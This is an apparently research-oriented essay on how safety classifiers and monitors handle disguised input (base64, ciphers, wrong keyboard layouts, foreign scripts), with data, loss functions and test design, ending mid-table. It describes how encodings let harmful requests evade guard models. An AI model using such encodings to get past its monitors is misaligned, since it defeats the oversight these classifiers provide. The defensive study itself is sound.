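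Training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages also makes the classifier's scores too high for real traffic. Suppose a classifier trained this way on base64 messages gives one message a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and that this score is accurate for the training mix. If only 50 in 10,000 real base64 messages are harmful, the odds fall to 9 × 50/9,950, or about 0.045, so the message has roughly a 4% chance of being harmful. The developer therefore has to set the flagging threshold on data that resembles real traffic. HaloGuard calibrates a separate threshold for each of its labels, which combine a verdict with a policy category, but its report does not describe separate thresholds for each transform.

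### The same shortcut with foreign scripts

HaloGuard's developers found a strong shortcut of this kind when they extended their classifier to other languages. An early version of the training data contained translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones. The resulting classifier treated non-Latin script as a sign of harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence.

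The developers responded by translating both members of each pair. The opposite imbalance also caused problems. In one uncontrolled build, harmless translations grew to 65.6% of the pool, and the classifier caught fewer harmful prompts on English benchmarks. The developers then limited the number of examples from each language in each subcategory and exempted the English examples from trimming.

*HaloGuard 1.0* calls this fix "only partial". The table shows the results for the smaller of the two classifiers (0.8 billion parameters) and the share of each group's training examples that were harmful.

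| Language group | Harmful share of training data | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic script | 27.7% | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 26.7% | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% | 8.7% |

The table's English FPR of 22.1% is probably the fairest baseline for the other languages. The accompanying text uses 4.3% instead, which would make the false alarm rate for Chinese, Japanese and Korean about five times the English rate, but that figure comes from separate English benchmarks. Measured against 22.1%, the false alarm rate for Chinese script is now close to that for English, while the rates for Indic and Southeast Asian languages are still much higher. Even the larger, 4-billion-parameter classifier flagged 60.7% of harmless Indic prompts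 and 52.6% of harmless Southeast Asian ones.

The developers attribute this partly to these two groups having the smallest share of harmful training examples. But their own figures show lower shares for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, for Arabic script and for the European group, all of which have far lower false positive rates. Two other reasons they give remain possible. They held back more of the data in these languages for testing, and they lost more harmful examples because translation models refused to translate them. The base model may also be weaker in these languages. Most of the Indic training examples were harmless, yet the classifier flagged two thirds of the harmless Indic prompts it was tested on. Balancing the labels therefore removes one reason to flag a script, but doesn't guarantee that the classifier can judge text written in it.

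The Chinese weather sentence is evidence only about languages. HaloGuard's developers use a pairing method that is well suited to preventing the shortcut with base64, but they don't report the false positive rate for each encoding or wrapper, which would confirm whether it works.

### False alarms that remain after balancing

Oblakov and colleagues transformed the same set of about 450 harmless Russian requests in eight ways and reported false alarms for each transform. The transforms changed only letters or wording, and none used base64.

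| Form of the harmless requests | FPR |
|---|---|
| Clean, all 4,234 requests | 1.6% |
| Clean, the 450 requests used for the transforms | 5.3% |
| All lower case | 3.3% |
| Inserted symbols | 8.4% |
| Informal rewrite | 10.7% |
| Replaced symbols | 12.7% |
| Russian in Latin letters | 13.1% |
| All capitals | 17.3% |
| Random capitals | 19.3% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 26.2% |

The wrong keyboard layout raises the false alarm rate about fivefold from 5.3%, the rate for the same 450 requests in plain text. The rate in the last row is 16 times that in the first, but the first row covers the full clean set, which is much larger and has a different composition. Each of the 450 requests chosen for transformation is matched with a harmful request from the same subject area, which makes them harder to classify even in plain text.

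That is still a large problem, and it affects text that people produce by accident. Russian speakers who switch between two keyboard layouts regularly type a few words in the wrong one, and many people leave caps lock on. The training data included both harmless and harmful examples of the two transforms with the highest false positive rates, so adding harmless copies did not bring those rates back down to the level of plain text.

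The developers tried repeatedly to improve on this. For the released version, they rebalanced the obfuscated examples in its predecessor's training data. This lowered the FPR on wrong-layout text from 35.8% to 26.2% but raised the FNR on the same transform from 6.1% to 12.5%. A later round aimed at reducing false alarms lowered the wrong-layout FPR to 22.2% and the FPR on a difficult English benchmark of harmless prompts from 61% to 20%. But the FNR on obfuscated harmful text rose from 9.7% to 11.6%, an increase too large to be due to chance, and the developers did not adopt that version.

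Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common harmful messages are. In traffic with the proportions of the invented example, the first rebalancing would each day prevent about 955 false alarms and let through about three more harmful messages. The same change looks much less attractive on a test set with nearly as many harmful texts as harmless ones, and the combined score on all obfuscated requests rose only from 0.849 to 0.852.

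Across six rounds of added data and one change of training objective, nothing reduced both types of error on obfuscated text at once. Three rounds added difficult harmless replies and closely matched pairs, and each reduced one type of error but increased the other. Averaging the weights of several models did not help either. Every experiment used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so Oblakov and colleagues cannot say whether the limit lies in the data or in the size of the model.

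The developers' comparison with other classifiers suggests that a larger model can reduce both errors. On the same obfuscated Russian requests, the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, an open family of classifiers, had an FPR of 12% and an FNR of 21%, while the version with 8 billion parameters had 5% and 15%. In a second family, YuFeng-XGuard, the larger version also did better on both. HiveTraceGuard-Pro had 13% for each error in that run. However, the developers ran each classifier only once and used their own test set.

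Size alone evidently doesn't stop a model from flagging harmless text typed in the wrong layout. The team considered using a 32-billion-parameter model to supply new labels, but on a sample of difficult cases it flagged 82.7% of the harmless wrong-layout requests, compared with 25.3% for the team's small classifier. Training on the larger model's labels would have taught the small classifier to treat the wrong layout as a sign of harm.

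### The case for blocking all text that the classifier cannot read

Some developers may reasonably want the classifier to learn the shortcut of treating all encoded text as harmful. If nobody can tell what an encoded message contains, and the worst possible content is bad enough, it may be right to block every such message and accept the false alarms.

This case is strongest for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the kind of harm that Sharma and colleagues set out to prevent. They are mainly concerned about people who lack expertise. Such a person would need accurate and detailed answers to most of a long series of questions, so the most dangerous technique is one that works reliably on almost any question in the field. An encoding that the guarded model can read and the classifier cannot would be such a technique. Blocking all text in that encoding would prevent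 this, and a legitimate user can usually resend the question in plain words.

Let *H* be the harm done by letting through one harmful message and *F* the harm done by blocking one harmless message. If 50 of 10,000 encoded messages are harmful, blocking them all is better than passing them all only if *H* is more than 199 times *F*. That seems likely for weapons capable of mass casualties, but the calculation should then count only the messages that seek help with such weapons, and their share is likely to be far smaller. If it were one in a million, *H* would have to be about a million times *F*. *H* is also close to zero if the guarded model can't decode the message either. A classifier that can read even part of the text may do better than blocking or passing everything.

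A classifier that can't read a message also can't limit the policy to one subject, because it can't distinguish a base64 string about nerve agents from one about a broken web page. A rule meant for a narrow, high-stakes field therefore becomes a ban on encoded text in every field, unless the developer restricts it in some other way, such as applying it only to a specialised biology service.

The people affected would include many with ordinary reasons for sending such text:

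- Programmers paste in configuration files, email source code and web pages that contain base64, and often want help with exactly that part.
- Analysts work with file data in hexadecimal, and anyone may want to know where a URL-encoded link leads.
- People write in non-Latin scripts, switch between alphabets, or use Greek letters in a formula.
- Some people with dyslexia spell by sound, and some who type with a switch or an eye tracker leave out letters. To a classifier, both can look like character noise.

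Someone who encoded a message for fun can easily resend it in plain words after a false alarm. Resending does not help a programmer whose question is about the encoded data, and a person who spells unconventionally may have no other version to send. These users would also get the same false alarm repeatedly, and an average across all users would hide this.

Anthropic's rule against setting up coded communication also covers messages that would disguise the reply so thoroughly that nobody could understand it without seeing the request. It isn't a general ban, though, and a request to decode a configuration file need not break it. Sharma and colleagues also treat a low false positive rate as a requirement for deployment. The first version of their classifiers, built mainly for robustness, refused substantially more requests than later versions, which were practical to use.

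### The missing figures from real traffic

The choice between these policies depends heavily on how many encoded messages real users send, how many of those are harmful, and how often classifiers flag the harmless ones. None of the studies discussed here reports these figures for a deployed service. Sharma and colleagues did not break down their 0.38-point rise in refusals by the form of the message, and a classifier can block a rare kind of text completely while barely changing the overall refusal rate. If one message in 1,000 contained base64, refusing all such messages would raise that rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

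Operators can look for such errors. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool Anthropic uses to group real conversations by subject while protecting users' privacy. The company examined groups that its safety classifiers had flagged but that seemed to raise little concern, and found false alarms on requests for résumé help and on the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures. The account gives no rates and does not mention encoded text. A similar analysis could sort flagged messages by transform, since a program can detect most base64 and decode it exactly. Reviewers could then label a random sample of the decoded messages, including some that the classifier had passed, to estimate the share that is harmful and the false positive rate.

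## What could a classifier be learning from transformed examples?

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on balanced sets of ROT13 and base64 copies, and it then gives the right verdict on most new examples of both. It may be classifying the disguised text by its meaning, or it may have learned something much narrower that will fail on disguises missing from the training data.

### Four possibilities

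The classifier may have memorised surface patterns that particular transforms produce. In ROT13, "the" always becomes `gur`, and base64 often ends in one or two equals signs. A classifier can associate these patterns with a label without decoding any of the text.

The classifier may have learned to detect whether text looks encoded, whatever the encoding. Many transforms share signs such as short tokens and few ordinary words, so the classifier can respond to encodings that weren't in its training data without decoding the text.

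The classifier may have learned to undo the particular mappings in its training data. ROT13 always turns "water" into `jngre`, so enough examples can teach the classifier to treat the two strings alike. Base64 takes more memorising, because the encoded form of "water" contains `d2F0`, `YXRl` or `dGVy` depending on the word's position in the text. A classifier that had learned all three could find the word at any position. But these mappings amount to a lookup table, and the table for ROT13 is useless for a Caesar cipher that moves letters five places and turns "water" into `bfyjw`.

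Finally, training may have taught the classifier to use its base model's existing ability to read transformed text, in which case it would classify the text by its meaning. That would fix the mismatched generalisation described earlier, and a modest number of labelled examples might be enough because they would not also have to teach decoding.

A classifier can learn different things from different transforms. It might learn to classify text with a few homoglyphs by its content, since most of the letters are intact, but recognise base64 only by its appearance.

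### What each possibility predicts

The first three columns of predictions concern harmful text. The table assumes that most of the transformed training examples were harmful.

| What the classifier has learned | New key | New transform in a known family | New family | Harmless encoded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The look of particular transforms | Misses it, unless it resembles the trained text | Misses it, unless it resembles the trained text | Misses it | Flags it in the trained transforms |
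| That text looks encoded | Flags it | Flags it | Flags it if it looks unusual | Flags it in almost any encoding |
| To undo particular mappings | Misses it | Catches it only where the rules overlap | Misses it | Passes it in the trained mappings |
| To apply an existing reading ability | Catches it if the base model can read it | Catches it if the base model can read it | Catches it if the base model can read it | Passes it wherever the base model can read it |

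With balanced examples, a classifier that relies on surface appearance would flag either all the text altered by a given transform or none of it, depending on its threshold.

Here too, harmless text in the same encoding is needed to distinguish a classifier that can read a new family of encodings from one that flags anything odd. The test works only if the words around the encoded string don't reveal the answer. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a guardrail for AI agents, includes a taxonomy that pairs risky messages with harmless ones. In its base64 pair, the harmless message asks the model to "decode and display" a string that means "Hello World", while the risky one asks it to decode and execute a string. A classifier could sort that pair by the words "display" and "execute" alone.

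A miss on a new key is also hard to interpret, because the classifier may have memorised the old key or its base model may be unable to read the new one. Oblakov and colleagues found a keyboard-layout mismatch, where the training and test tables differed on a few letters. The mismatch is consistent with a classifier that has learned particular mappings, but it doesn't rule out a base model that reads the encoded text poorly. To tell these explanations apart, a developer has to measure what the base model can read as well as what the classifier flags.

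### The goal written as an equation

Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's verdict on a text *x*, and let *T* be a transform that keeps the meaning of the text. The goal is then

*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

for every text *x* and every such transform *T*. Mathematicians call this invariance: the verdict stays the same when the writing changes.

The equation doesn't require verdicts to be correct. A classifier can satisfy it by passing every text or by flagging every text. It is useful only if the classifier is also accurate on plain text, because the correct verdict on *x* then carries over to *T*(*x*). Like label inheritance, it applies only where the policy concerns a text's meaning.

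Full invariance would extend to combinations of transforms. If *f* is invariant to both ROT13 and base64 on every text, including text that is already encoded, it gives the same verdict on the fern sentence, on its ROT13 version, and on the base64 encoding of that version. A training set with one transform per seed only includes transforms of plain text, so good results on ROT13 and base64 separately do not guarantee a good result on the two together.

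### Labels alone, or a penalty for disagreement

Plain augmentation pursues this goal indirectly. It gives the classifier a text and its transformed copy, both with the correct label *y*, and penalises each wrong verdict separately:

augmentation loss = ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + ℓ(*f*(*T*(*x*)), *y*)

Here *f* gives the probability that the text is harmful, and ℓ is the usual cross-entropy penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The formula doesn't compare the classifier's predictions for the text and its copy. In practice, training usually treats the two as unrelated examples.

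A consistency loss adds that comparison:

consistency objective = ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ · *d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*T*(*x*)))

The function *d* measures the difference between the two verdicts, for instance as the absolute difference between the two probabilities, and λ sets the weight of that difference. The table shows both penalties for the harmless fern sentence, using invented probabilities.

| Harm score, plain | Harm score, base64 | Augmentation loss | Disagreement penalty |
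|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.02 | 0 |

The last row shows why the disagreement penalty can't stand alone. Both verdicts are poor, but they agree, so the penalty is zero.

A classifier that got every example exactly right would satisfy both objectives, so they differ only in how they penalize an imperfect one. The disagreement term needs no labels, so a developer could compute it on unlabelled text, such as ordinary traffic. But neither objective includes a term for transforms missing from the training data. Any benefit on those transforms has to come indirectly, from what the classifier learns in order to give consistent outputs on the transforms it is trained on.

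The two small classifiers with documented recipes both use the first objective. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports training with ordinary cross-entropy loss on the label. Oblakov and colleagues compute the loss only on the verdict and the end-of-output marker.

### Guard models trained for consistency

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) is the clearest recent example of training a safeguard classifier on disagreement. It used paraphrases of an assistant's replies, with no encodings. One classifier in the study gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." only 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

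For each reply, a language model wrote several paraphrases and discarded any it judged to have changed the meaning. The classifier scored the remaining versions, and a rule combined the scores into one target. Training reduced the average absolute distance between each score and that target. The method uses no human labels, so sensible verdicts depend entirely on the target.

When Pinneri and Louizos used the mean score as the target, the classifiers changed their verdicts less often but drifted towards labelling everything safe, and accuracy fell. They had better results with a rule based on the spread of the scores. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the rule sets the target near the lower scores.

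With that rule, verdicts became more stable in all six models tested, and accuracy on a human-labeled benchmark rose in five. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, the share of replies with at least one paraphrase that reversed the verdict fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, averaged over three confidence bands. Accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles absent from training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, and concluded that the gains carry over to them. Their figures support this for replies the classifier had confidently rated unsafe, where reversals fell in all six models. Among replies it had confidently rated safe, reversals increased in three of the six.

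Some of the remaining disagreement may be legitimate, because the paraphrases did not always keep the meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs that the checking model accepted met the chosen threshold for similarity. A stricter setting raised this above 90%, but the model then accepted fewer than 7% of the matching pairs. One paraphrase of "Don't let anyone in." was "Prevent any unauthorized access.", which allows authorized people in. A classifier that learns to ignore such differences may lose distinctions it needs.

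Encodings avoid this problem because a program can check that decoding recovers the original text exactly. However, a classifier that can interpret both paraphrases may be unable to interpret base64 at all. None of the works discussed here trained a safeguard classifier to give matching outputs for a text and its encoded copy.

In that situation the label term would be essential. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model for answering questions about medical images, when trained on agreement alone, learned to answer "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance. Adding a penalty for wrong answers fixed this, and the resulting objective is much like the one above. A classifier that can't decode half of its examples could achieve agreement just as easily by giving every text the same score.

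Developers have also applied consistency training to the assistant itself. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes two versions. One trains the model to answer an altered prompt as it originally answered the clean prompt, and the other trains it to have similar internal activations on both prompts. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that training on answers protected more strongly against jailbreaks, while training on activations had almost no effect on refusals of harmless requests. Neither method trains a separate classifier. The 2026 paper also cites evidence that consistency training can make existing misalignment worse. A classifier seems likely to face the same risk, because training it to give the same verdict on every version of a text can spread a wrong verdict from the plain text to the transformed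 versions.

### Reading ability sets a ceiling

Whichever objective a developer chooses, the classifier can use only the information it can extract from the text. Suppose it can extract the meaning of 30% of the messages in some encoding, and among those it catches 90% of the harmful ones and flags 2% of the harmless ones. It can't distinguish harmful from harmless messages in the other 70%, except through clues such as length.

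If the classifier passes every message it can't read, it catches 27% of all harmful messages and has a false positive rate of 0.6%. If it flags them all, it catches 97% but has a false positive rate of 70.6%. The catch rate exceeds the false positive rate by 26.4 percentage points in both cases. Changing the threshold moves both rates together, and the gap between them can never exceed the share of messages the classifier can read.

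This is a simplified case, since models often read only part of a message. It is also an upper limit, and a classifier may fall well short of it. The probes of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, detected harmful content in some messages that the classifiers passed.

*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for the ceiling in a large model. The researchers translated 2,800 English examples into 52 other natural languages and 20 ciphers, including base64 and Caesar ciphers. They then trained a small classifier on the activations of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, using half of the resulting 73 languages. Its average accuracy was 86.2% on natural languages and 73.1% on ciphers.

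A separate score measures how well the model represents each language. It compares how similar the activations for an English sentence are to those for its own translation and to those for an unrelated translation. A large difference means the model represents meaning in much the same way in both languages. The difference was much smaller for ciphers, which is consistent with the lower accuracy on them. But ciphers also differ from natural languages in other ways, and the accuracy figures include languages used in training, so this comparison alone can't establish the cause of the lower accuracy.

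### What changed when a model learned five ciphers

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested the ceiling more directly by raising it. They trained probes on the activations of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the model behind Llama Guard 3, to detect help with biological weapons. They then disguised users' messages with five ciphers that are rare in pretraining data.

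For each cipher, He and colleagues ran the probes, without retraining them, on the original model and on a copy that had learned the cipher. The copy had an adapter, a small set of extra weights, trained for 1,000 steps with 32 examples per step. The examples came from real chat conversations written in the cipher and explanations of how to encode and decode it.

Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results for the probe design that He and colleagues propose.

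| Cipher | "water" becomes | AUROC, original model | AUROC, after learning the cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character codes | `119_97_116_101_114` | 0.613 | 0.980 |
| Letters reordered by Fibonacci numbers | `etawr` | 0.620 | 0.988 |
| Polybius square | Ten digits, two for each letter | 0.615 | 0.971 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | `awetr` | 0.642 | 0.989 |
| Shuffled alphabet | Five letters from a fixed substitution table | 0.615 | 0.987 |

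The same probe scored 0.999 on plain text. Across this probe and three other designs, scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.67 on the original model and from 0.96 to 0.99 on the models with adapters. The low scores are still somewhat better than chance, but differences in length or leftover punctuation could produce them even if the model did not understand the text.

This is strong evidence that the probes had failed because the model couldn't read the cipher. The adapters were trained on encoded conversations, and He and colleagues describe no harm labels in that data. Once the model could process the cipher, probes developed for the original model worked almost as well as before. A related experiment with natural languages also supports this, since probes trained only on English reached 0.997 on other languages, almost the same as probes trained on all the languages.

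The scores after training may overstate how well the probe would work in use. On average, it put about 1.7% of pairs of one harmful and one harmless example in the wrong order, 17 times the 0.1% for plain text. AUROC is also a poor guide to performance at the low false positive rates that a deployed system needs, as He and colleagues point out. On their ordinary biological test sets, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.98, but only 0.82 when the measure was restricted to false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. They do not report this restricted score for the ciphers.

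The experiment also differs from augmentation in two important ways. First, the probe takes its input from the model that learned the cipher, so it shares that model's new ability. A separate classifier would gain nothing when the guarded model learned a new cipher, and the gap between what the two can read would grow. Second, He and colleagues taught the model to read the cipher without teaching it new verdicts, whereas augmentation supplies verdicts and leaves the classifier to learn to read the cipher from the labelled examples. Their result therefore doesn't show that labelled ROT13 examples give a classifier a general ability to judge encoded text.

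The work of He and colleagues suggests another approach, in which a developer first teaches the classifier's base model to decode common transforms of ordinary text and then trains it to judge whether text is harmful. The first stage would need no harmful examples, and a program could generate the data and check it exactly. He and colleagues used adapters to imitate an attacker who fine-tunes the guarded model, so they did not test this idea on a classifier.

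### Covering known disguises and learning intent

*HaloGuard 1.0* states that its fixed transforms are meant to cover common disguises, not to teach arbitrary decoding. A classifier could meet that aim by learning particular mappings, even if it failed on a new key or a new family of transforms. This modest aim suits the smaller HaloGuard model, which has only 0.8 billion parameters.

Elsewhere, *HaloGuard 1.0* goes further, listing encodings among the inputs the classifier should handle and naming sensitivity to intent as the key requirement for all of them. The argument depends on pairing harmful prompts with harmless ones, which is supposed to leave intent as the only difference the classifier can use.

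That can hold only for text the classifier can read, since pairing does not reveal the intent behind a base64 string. Even plain text can contain other clues. The developers build the harmless partners from nine fixed angles, such as law, history and journalism, so a classifier might learn to recognise those angles instead of judging what the user wants.

Oblakov and colleagues set a similarly broad goal for HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which should distinguish harmful intent from harmless discussion of the same topic even when the surface form of the text changes. The released system does not restore disguised text to normal before classification, so a single model with 0.6 billion parameters has to both interpret the text and classify it.

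A classifier can also read a text correctly and still misjudge its intent. He and colleagues wrote 448 harmless prompts that mentioned dangerous organisms or toxins, including crossword clues and requests to correct typing errors. All their probes, and a classifier made by fine-tuning a language model, did worse on these prompts than on the ordinary biological tests. A classifier that flags a crossword clue because it names a toxin could still satisfy *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*), in which case it would also flag the same clue in base64.

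## How can a test tell memorising from generalising?

The four possibilities predict different verdicts on text that was not in the training data. A developer can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time between the training data and the test. The weakest tests change only the sentences, and stronger ones change the key, the transform or the whole family of transforms.

### A ladder of tests

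The table lists the tests from weakest to strongest, for a classifier whose training data included ROT13 and base64 copies, with one transform per seed. The classifier passes a test if it catches most of the harmful texts and flags few of the harmless ones.

| What is new in the test | Example | A pass shows | A pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the seeds | A new sentence in ROT13 | The classifier has not merely memorised its training texts | That it can handle any other transform |
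| The key | `Bfyjw ymj kjws ts Kwnifd.` (the fern sentence, five places along) | It does not depend on ROT13's own spellings | That it can handle ciphers that work differently |
| The combination | ROT13, then base64 | It can deal with two known layers at once | That it can deal with an unknown layer |
| One transform | Hexadecimal | Its ability extends to a relative of base64 | That its ability extends to unrelated transforms |
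| A whole family | Homoglyphs | It can handle a different kind of disguise | That augmentation is the reason, since the base model may have read such text all along |
| Transforms chosen by people who do not know the training list | Whatever they pick | The developer's own habits did not make the test easy | That it will withstand people who see its verdicts and try again |

The order is approximate, because a cipher with a new random alphabet may be much harder than a new transform that closely resembles an old one, such as all capitals after training on random capitals. New keys are a useful test only for ciphers that have many of them. A Caesar cipher has only 25, so a developer can train on them all. Two randomly shuffled alphabets match on only one letter on average, so memorising the table for one barely helps with decoding the other.

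*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) builds part of this ladder into a benchmark called CIFR, which tests monitors meant to detect customers who use a fine-tuning service to teach a model a cipher. The training ciphers are two random alphabets, character codes, and a scheme that hides each word of a message at the start of a line of verse. The harder tests add a third random alphabet, a scheme that hides the word at the end of the line, and a keyed Polybius square, which turns letters into grid coordinates.

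The paper counts the Polybius square as an unseen family, but it also describes the square as a simple substitution cipher, which is equally true of the character codes and the random alphabets. A stricter reader could call the square a new member of a known family, which would make the test weaker evidence of generalisation. Anyone reporting a result on an unseen family therefore needs to list what the training data contained.

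A transform that is absent from training can still influence the developer's choices. Oblakov and colleagues tested three transforms that their training data lacked: all lower case, all capitals and an informal rewrite. Scores on that test set influenced which versions of the classifier they kept, so they warn that the results may be optimistic. To avoid this problem, they reserved a separate set before development began and ran the finished classifier on it once.

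Leaving a transform out of safety training does not remove it from pretraining, so a classifier that passes on held-out base64 may be using an ability the base model already had. Testing on a newly invented cipher rules this out. A classifier that passes on base64 but fails on the invented cipher is probably relying on what its base model could already read.

Testing a classifier on new examples from its training datasets can overstate how well it generalises. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts using 18 datasets. On new examples from the same datasets, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.997. When Fomin instead tested on each dataset after training on the other 17, the pooled AUROC fell to 0.912. Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could do well by recognising where a prompt came from.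 A separate classifier trained to identify a prompt's source dataset was right 96.6% of the time.

These were ordinary datasets, but the same rotation would work for transforms. It would also show which transforms reduce accuracy most. In Fomin's comparison, the loss ranged from 1.2 percentage points on one dataset to 25.4 on another. The main drawback is that each transform needs a new training run. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that training the smaller HaloGuard model takes eight hours on two processors, so leaving out each of its 31 transforms once would take about ten days on that hardware.

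### Controls

Suppose three classifiers each catch 80% of the harmful texts in a cipher absent from their training data. The other rows of this invented example show why that figure alone is not very informative.

| Share of texts flagged | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, new cipher | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Harmless twins, new cipher | 76% | 3% | 3% |
| The same harmful texts in plain form | 95% | 95% | 95% |
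| Harmful, new cipher, after training without augmentation | 15% | 79% | 15% |

Classifier A flags almost everything in the cipher. Classifier B distinguishes harmful texts from harmless ones, but it did so nearly as well before it was trained on any transformed examples. Only classifier C's results are evidence that augmentation taught it something it could use on a new cipher.

The plain-text row separates the effect of the disguise from the difficulty of the seeds. Oblakov and colleagues report that HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 12.5% of harmful requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout and 4.1% of the same requests in plain text, so the disguise accounts for about eight percentage points of the error. Without that baseline, unusually hard seeds would make every transform look dangerous.

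A classifier trained with augmentation should be compared with one that differs only in lacking it. Augmentation adds training examples, so the comparison classifier should receive the same number of extra examples in plain text. Oblakov and colleagues compared their classifier with its untrained base model, but they also changed the prompt and the scoring, and they say the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. The CIFR experiments include a cleaner comparison, which starts with a probe trained only on plain text and adds cipher families to the training data step by step.

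The developer also has to check that the guarded model can read the test texts, since it matters little if the classifier misses a text the model cannot read. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* describes two ciphers left out of its benchmark, a simple form of RSA and an autokey cipher. The fine-tuned model could not produce harmful answers in either. The rejected texts are worth keeping to retest when the guarded model changes.

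Finally, a developer should train each version several times from different random starting points, because two runs on identical data give slightly different classifiers. Oblakov and colleagues trained their released recipe three times. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful texts caught, averaged 0.844 on obfuscated requests, with a standard deviation of 0.011. The rebalancing described earlier raised that score by only 0.003, which random variation between runs could easily produce.

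### Scores that reward flagging everything

Many test sets contain only attacks and are usually scored by recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches. A classifier can get perfect recall on such a set by flagging everything. Oblakov and colleagues point out that their reserved set has this weakness, because all 156 of its requests are attacks.

CIFR shows how this can distort a comparison. Its benchmark includes harmless messages in plain text but none in cipher. One monitor, a version of Claude instructed to reject encrypted messages, caught every harmful message in the five ciphers that look encoded. In the two schemes that hide words in lines of verse, it caught 45.8% and 80.7%. A monitor that flagged whatever looks encoded would produce much the same pattern, and the benchmark could not reveal that it was doing so. The same doubt applies to the other monitors' scores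 on these ciphers.

Adding harmless texts to a test does not help if the main score barely reflects mistakes on them. If a share *h* of the test texts is harmful, a classifier that flags everything gets an F1 of 2*h* / (1 + *h*). That is 0.67 when half the texts are harmful and 0.89 when four fifths are. When Oblakov and colleagues ran 35 classifiers on the public benchmark XSafety, the three with the highest F1 scores flagged between 97.5% and 100% of the harmless prompts.

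It is better to report the FNR and FPR separately for each transform, at a threshold chosen before the test. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors for malicious instructions, describes a similar method for datasets, called Gate AI, which fixes one threshold at a low FPR and then leaves out whole datasets to see whether the threshold still works. For transforms, the developer would choose the threshold on known ones and keep it for the held-out ones. Choosing a new threshold for each held-out transform would use information the developer will not have when a new transform appears.

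### Leakage

Leakage occurs when test material also appears in training, so the classifier can score well by memorising. Augmentation makes accidental leakage more likely. If a program splits the examples at random after encoding them, the ROT13 copy of the fern sentence may go into training and the base64 copy into the test. A classifier that can decode both may then recall the label from training instead of inferring it from the content.

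*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a data split that keeps related examples together. Each prompt forms a group with its harmless partner, every disguised or rephrased copy and all translations, and a program assigns the whole group to training, evaluation or test. If the harmful prompt were in training and its harmless partner in the test, the result would partly measure whether the classifier recognised their shared topic.

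This protects against leaked seeds but does not keep any transform out of training, since every component can contain every transform. A test of generalisation needs both the seeds and the transform to be new to the classifier.

Developers who did not split by component can search for overlap afterwards, but the search misses duplicates that a transform has hidden. Oblakov and colleagues looked for runs of words shared between their test sets and all 736,803 texts in the training corpus. To check the method, they put test examples back into the corpus, and the scan matched them completely. It also found a large overlap when they cut off a fifth of each example.

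The scan can miss overlap with the training data when the wording changes. It found that at least 27.1% of a Russian set of 4,417 attacks overlapped with the training data, but it found only 0.07% for an English translation with the same content. Some rows of the Russian set had also been used as seeds for obfuscated training examples, and the scan cannot detect that kind of overlap either.

Rescoring after removing the overlap also does not show whether a classifier memorised the overlapping rows. HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed only four of the 4,417 Russian attacks, and its recall changed by less than 0.001 whichever overlapping rows the team removed. With so few misses, recall could hardly have changed whether or not the classifier had memorised those rows.

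A looser matching rule would not solve the problem, because it can discard too much data. An early version of the team's filter compared four-character fragments and discarded between 92% and 96% of the candidate training rows. Comparing seed identifiers is much more reliable. Rows that were already transformed in a public dataset have no seed identifier, so a program would have to try undoing the common transforms before comparing the texts. The scan's own check could also include disguised copies of the test examples to measure how many the scan misses.

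### How much a few hundred texts can show

HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 43 of about 345 harmful requests typed in the wrong layout. On another 345 requests of the same kind, it would probably miss a slightly different number. A 95% Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the underlying rate. For an observed rate *p* in *n* texts, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

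For 43 misses in 345, the interval runs from 9.4% to 16.4%. The formula also gives a sensible interval when a classifier misses nothing. For 0 misses in 345, the upper limit is 1.1%.

The next table applies it to five transforms that were in the training data. The counts are calculated from the published rates, assuming 345 texts per form, although some forms have up to three fewer.

| Form of the harmful requests | Misses | FNR | 95% interval |
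|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14 | 4.1% | 2.4% to 6.7% |
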